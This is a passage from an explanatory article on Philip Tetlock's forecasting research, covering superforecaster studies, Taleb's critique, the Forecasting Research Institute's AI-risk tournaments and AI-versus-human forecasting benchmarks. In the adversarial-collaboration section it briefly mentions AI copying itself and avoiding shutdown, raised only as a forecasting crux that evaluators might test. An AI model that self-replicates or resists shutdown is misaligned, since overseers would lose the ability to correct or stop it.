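That method was an algorithm that combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as the superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result toward 0% or 100%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, therefore calls the popular claim a misconception. The project's forecasters did about as well in a prediction market as the analysts did in theirs, and the simple average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts'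 market. On this reading, much of the 34.7% came from the way the forecasts were combined and not from better forecasters. The researchers also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

Some of the confusion came from the project itself. Mellers and co-authors wrote in a 2017 paper that Goldstein's study had found superforecasters to be about 30% better than the analysts, but the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. Two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, have since conceded that the company has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and that imprecise language on its website added to the confusion. They also note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared. They suggest he may have seen forecasts from the previous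 season, but they do not know.

The study also doesn't strictly compare amateurs with experts. Analysts in the market could trade on questions far from their specialties, and nobody knows how many did. It is also unclear how well the market represents the agencies' ordinary work. An earlier paper argued that the market was more accurate than written intelligence reports, but Mandel (2019) argues that it is too soon to tell. The reports seldom give numbers, so five other analysts had to guess what probabilities their writers had in mind.

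It is still impressive that a good algorithm, combining forecasts from a crowd without secret information, beat a market of people who had it. Yet the agencies that paid for this research have made little use of it. *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) finds that they have struggled to work crowd forecasts into their analysis. Better forecasts still seem to be needed. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident, though the fault seemed to be correctable.

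### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb's quarrel with Tetlock grew sharper after the tournament. In a 2022 article, Taleb and co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" that used sports-like contests to assess extreme risks. They are concerned with fat-tailed events, such as wars and pandemics, where a few huge cases cause most of the harm. A yes-or-no question about whether a war will begin does not distinguish a war that kills a thousand people from one that kills a hundred million. Taleb instead wants a survival function, which gives the probability that losses will exceed any given size.

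A related weakness of the Brier score is that it barely penalizes forecasters for ignoring unlikely catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening this year and a forecaster puts it at zero, the expected penalty is 2 × 0.01², or 0.0002, which is too small to detect in a tournament of realistic length. Someone who ignores every such risk can still look like an excellent forecaster for decades.

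Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in a paper that appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023. They said that the project never set out to measure extreme risks. IARPA had asked for better answers to questions in the 10% to 90% range, and the project provided them. They used a simple model of warnings to show why such improvements are valuable. To catch half of all real threats, ordinary forecasters in the model must accept false alarms in 31% of the cases where there is no threat, while superforecasters must accept them in only 16%. Policymakers must decide how many false alarms to tolerate, but better forecasters give them better options.

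Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution requires probabilities. A government cannot prepare for every imaginable disaster, and when it chooses among them it relies on a judgment, stated or not, of how likely they are. They ask what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

They also conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to lose power as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested where this happens. They agreed that extreme risks call for other measures, such as logarithmic scoring, which severely penalizes a forecaster for giving a tiny probability to something that then occurs. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) still argued in *The Probability Conflation* that expert judgment fails to reflect tail risk.

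Taleb is right that a good record on IARPA's questions does not show that someone can judge catastrophes well. But that is no reason to doubt the record, and "masquerade" is unfair to researchers who said what kind of questions they had scored. Whether skill at those questions carries over to judging catastrophes is an empirical question that the tournament could not settle.

### *Superforecasting* and the company

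Tetlock and Dan Gardner described the project for general readers in *Superforecasting* (2015), a *New York Times* bestseller. They write that foresight comes from habits of thought that people can learn and is not "a mysterious gift bestowed at birth." The experiments partly support this. Training helped, but only modestly, and the best forecasters were also unusually intelligent.

In his 2015 talk, Tetlock contrasted the columnist Thomas Friedman with Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska. Flack was a superforecaster who had been scored on hundreds of predictions. Friedman's predictions were too vague to score, so nobody could say how good they were. At Gardner's urging, the project had invited well-known pundits to compete, and more than 90% declined.

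Businesses, especially in finance, began asking the team for forecasts, and in 2015 Tetlock and Mellers founded Good Judgment Inc. to supply them. The company sells superforecasters' predictions and trains other organisations' staff. It finds new talent through a public website, Good Judgment Open. It has also run forecasting tournaments for clients, including a State Department bureau that deals with narcotics and law enforcement. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) examined the bureau's use of the tournaments in a case study. Good Judgment Inc. also helped the British government start an internal tournament called Cosmic Bazaar.

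One of the company's successes came early in the Covid-19 pandemic. On 17 March 2020, when the United States had reported fewer than 100 deaths, the midpoint of its forecasts for deaths worldwide by the end of March 2021 was about 2.5 million. The recorded figure was 2,818,245. The company offers this example, so it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts are on average.

It did less well on Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In early 2022 its superforecasters put the probability below 50%. A single forecast like this doesn't discredit a forecaster, but it hurts their score. A forecast of 40%, for example, would have earned a Brier score of 0.72, worse than the 0.5 for a forecast of 50%. In their review afterwards, the forecasters said that one person's decision is harder to predict than a group's, and that they should be humbler about what anyone can know about a single leader's thinking.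 This explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if they had given it before the invasion and moved their forecasts closer to 50%.

Tetlock and Mellers remain co-founders, but by 2022 they had handed over daily management of the company to concentrate on research. Mellers began studying why some teams in the tournament flourished while others met once or twice and fell apart. An early finding was that groups do well when their most confident members are also their most accurate, and go badly wrong when they are not.

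## What does he do at the Forecasting Research Institute?

At the Forecasting Research Institute, Tetlock studies questions whose answers may not be known for decades, if ever, such as whether humanity will survive the century. The Good Judgment Project, by contrast, scored forecasts about near-term events.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced itself publicly in December 2022, naming a core team of Tetlock, Michael Page, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs. Rosenberg, now chief executive, recalls in a comment on the forum post *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that he co-founded the institute with Tetlock and others. The announcement gives no founding date, but it calls the institute new and describes a tournament that ended in October 2022 as recently completed. The best estimate of the founding year is therefore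 2022, although the group was already running that tournament in June.

Tetlock is the Forecasting Research Institute's chief scientist (*About FRI*) and president (Harford). He is usually a senior co-author on its papers, listed at or near the end, while Karger or Rosenberg tends to be listed near the front. Some of the institute's work on AI does not list him as an author.

The founders chose problems that earlier tournaments had mostly avoided, including very unlikely events, outcomes that are far in the future or that nobody will observe, and subjects too complex for a single forecast. The Brier score is little help with these. One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The hope is that the best way to predict the answers of people who have thought hard about a question is to think hard about it too. But if a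 group shares a mistake, the method will reward its members for repeating it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's first big study ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, the top group from Tetlock and Mellers's earlier project. They estimated the chances of disasters from nuclear weapons, disease and artificial intelligence (AI), among other things. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that people in policy debates assume such risks are large enough to matter but rarely state the probability they start from.

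Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, discussed the questions and produced a joint document with the best case for the team's median forecast and the reasons for going higher or lower. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. These were the median estimates for the period to 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

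| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People who worried more about one danger also tended to worry more about the others, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

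*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock co-authored, offers an explanation for why four months of argument didn't change forecasters' minds. If they had been carefully weighing clues about the distant future, the arguments should have moved them. Their lack of movement is less surprising if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. In support, the paper reports that those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

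Only part of this evidence is persuasive. An unbiased person who expects the danger to come from machines far more advanced than today's would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. Misjudging other people's views is a better sign of bias. But the superforecasters did not change their views either, and the evidence in the paper's abstract is only about their opponents.

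The format may have been partly to blame. Participants commenting on the announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates, and one wished for live calls. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

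The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of tiny probabilities. In an accompanying survey of college graduates, the estimated risks of extinction fell by about six orders of magnitude when the researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the roughly eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38%.

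### How the short-range forecasts fared

Some of the tournament's questions had early deadlines, and 38 of the 172 had known answers by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

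| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance would get a Brier score of 1.91, close to the worst possible score of 2. The experts' forecast of 8.6% would score 1.67, which is also very poor.

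Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

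Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But their individual forecasts failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", much as the experts in *Expert Political Judgment* had failed to beat extrapolation. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show an advantage over the trend rule.

The tournament was also meant to help settle whose long-range estimates deserve trust, but so far it has not. The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Nassim Taleb's doubt about whether skill at ordinary questions carries over to catastrophes therefore remains unanswered, though any conclusion drawn from only 38 questions is weak. More questions are due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom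 will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

### Looking for evidence that would change minds

The institute had asked people in the tournament to persuade each other. It then tried adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together and decide in advance what evidence would count for each side.

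The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that recruited 22 people in April and May 2023, 11 of them worried about AI and 11 sceptical. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried group were all experts, found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", the questions whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk by 2100. Most of these questions were due to be answered by 2030.

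A forecaster's estimates for the different ways a crux could resolve must be consistent with their current estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and gives a particular warning sign an even chance of appearing. If its appearance would raise their estimate to 30%, its absence must lower it to 10%, because the two estimates have to average 20%. Someone who says the sign's appearance would alarm them but its absence wouldn't reassure them is being inconsistent.

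One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said such a demonstration would shift their views. The worried group said they would be somewhat reassured if years went by without one. The participants' answers implied that one of the best cruxes would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2.

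The median estimate among the worried fell from 25% to 20%, and among the sceptics it rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments, and with 11 people in a group, one or two can shift the median. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Disbelief in powerful AI does not explain it either, because the sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 machines would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work, and the worried group gave 88%. They differed over what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

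Tetlock, Rosenberg, Karger and five others published "Belief updating in AI-risk debates" in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. It covers two such studies, of which the 2023 project is almost certainly one. According to its abstract, on Tetlock's Wharton School profile, "neither group changed its long-term risk estimates". The groups disagreed less when asked about later centuries, and both put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI by 2500 and beyond at 30% to 40%. Those outcomes included severe declines in population or well-being as well as extinction, so the sceptics had not come to share the other side's main fear.

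These papers are also the best guide to Tetlock's recent public position on AI risk, though the probabilities in them are the participants' forecasts, not his own. He and his co-authors make two modest claims: that structured disagreement can inform a high-stakes debate, and that there are "limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve" with rare or unprecedented events.

Outside the institute, Tetlock has used the same method on political psychology. With six other researchers, he tested whether conservatives, or people at either political extreme, are slower to change their beliefs in response to evidence. Among 6,181 Americans, the differences were tiny. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Tetlock, Calvin Isch and Cory Clark asked 29 scholars how adversarial collaborations had affected them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted,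 24% reported no shift, and 41% called it complicated. All 29 had finished their projects, so the results probably make the method look better than it is, because they leave out collaborations that broke down in anger.

### A standing panel on AI

In November 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people every month for three years. The first survey had gone out that summer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Tetlock is one of the paper's 23 authors, and it opens with a complaint typical of him, that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". Open Philanthropy supported the panel with a grant of $1,071,000 (*Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*).

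One question asked panelists to predict other people's judgments, but the institute's wording at the launch of LEAP blurred the difference between that and directly forecasting what AI would do. According to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*, outside readers spotted the error and the institute revised both the report and the post.

The panel has repeated the tournament's main mistake of underestimating AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that actual results on such tests exceeded most panelists' near-term expectations.

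The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports forecasts of when AI will outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The superforecasters therefore no longer expected slower progress than the experts. Given how often both groups have underestimated the pace of AI progress, these dates are more likely to be too late than too early.

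### ForecastBench and the AI forecasters

Tetlock has also studied whether AI can help people forecast. With Philipp Schoenegger and others, he gave 991 people six forecasting questions and access to a language model. One version gave advice in the manner of a superforecaster, while another was designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. People using either version were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, which had a weaker model that offered no numerical predictions. The researchers concluded that a strong assistant, "even a noisy one", can help. Six questions are too few to support a much stronger conclusion, and leaving out one outlier question raised the benefit of the superforecaster version to 41% but that of the overconfident version to only 29%.

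In a related paper, Tetlock and colleagues found that the combined predictions of a crowd of language models could match those of a human crowd. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), with Tetlock as last author, introduced an ongoing test of AI models on 1,000 computer-generated questions that are regularly replaced. Every question is about the future, so no model can have read the answer in its training data. On a sample of 200 questions, superforecasters clearly beat the best model.

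ForecastBench uses the one-sided Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had scored 0.101, or 0.202 on the scale from 0 to 2. Superforecasters were still modestly ahead.

In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from the company Cassi AI first among AI systems. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from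 prediction platforms, which call for more judgment than questions about prices or temperatures.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The test for Cassi's system gave a *p*-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal skill but could also fit a small difference in either direction.

*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment Inc., the forecasting company Tetlock also co-founded, points out that the superforecasters last answered ForecastBench's questions in July 2024. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are much of what makes superforecasters good. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of newer questions, but admits that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also notes that when GPT-4.5 was given prediction-market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. A model can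 score well by copying a good market's prices without adding any information to them.

Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its complaint about the old baseline is correct. Its complaint about solitary forecasters is only partly right. The human benchmark is the median of the superforecasters' forecasts, which captures some of the benefit of a crowd but none of the benefit of working as a team.

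Later results of 2026 also put the best machines very close to the best people:

- In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).
- In October Harford reported ForecastBench scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI, on the institute's Brier Index, where constant 50–50 answers earn 50. Ordinary people scored 62.8.
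- On 1 December Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out luck. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares the cup to an exhibition match, because it is not a strict head-to-head test. The professionals' contest is better evidence, and it also points to near-equality. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people, and now thinks they are close. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should replace the oldest part of its comparison.

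Staff at the institute have already turned to harder tests. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes conversations with them about conditional forecasts, such as how a change in policy would affect crime. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. To study cause and effect, its researchers are using the strategy game *Freeciv* because, unlike with a real election, they can go back to a saved point, change one thing and see what follows.

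Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, by the end of the year.
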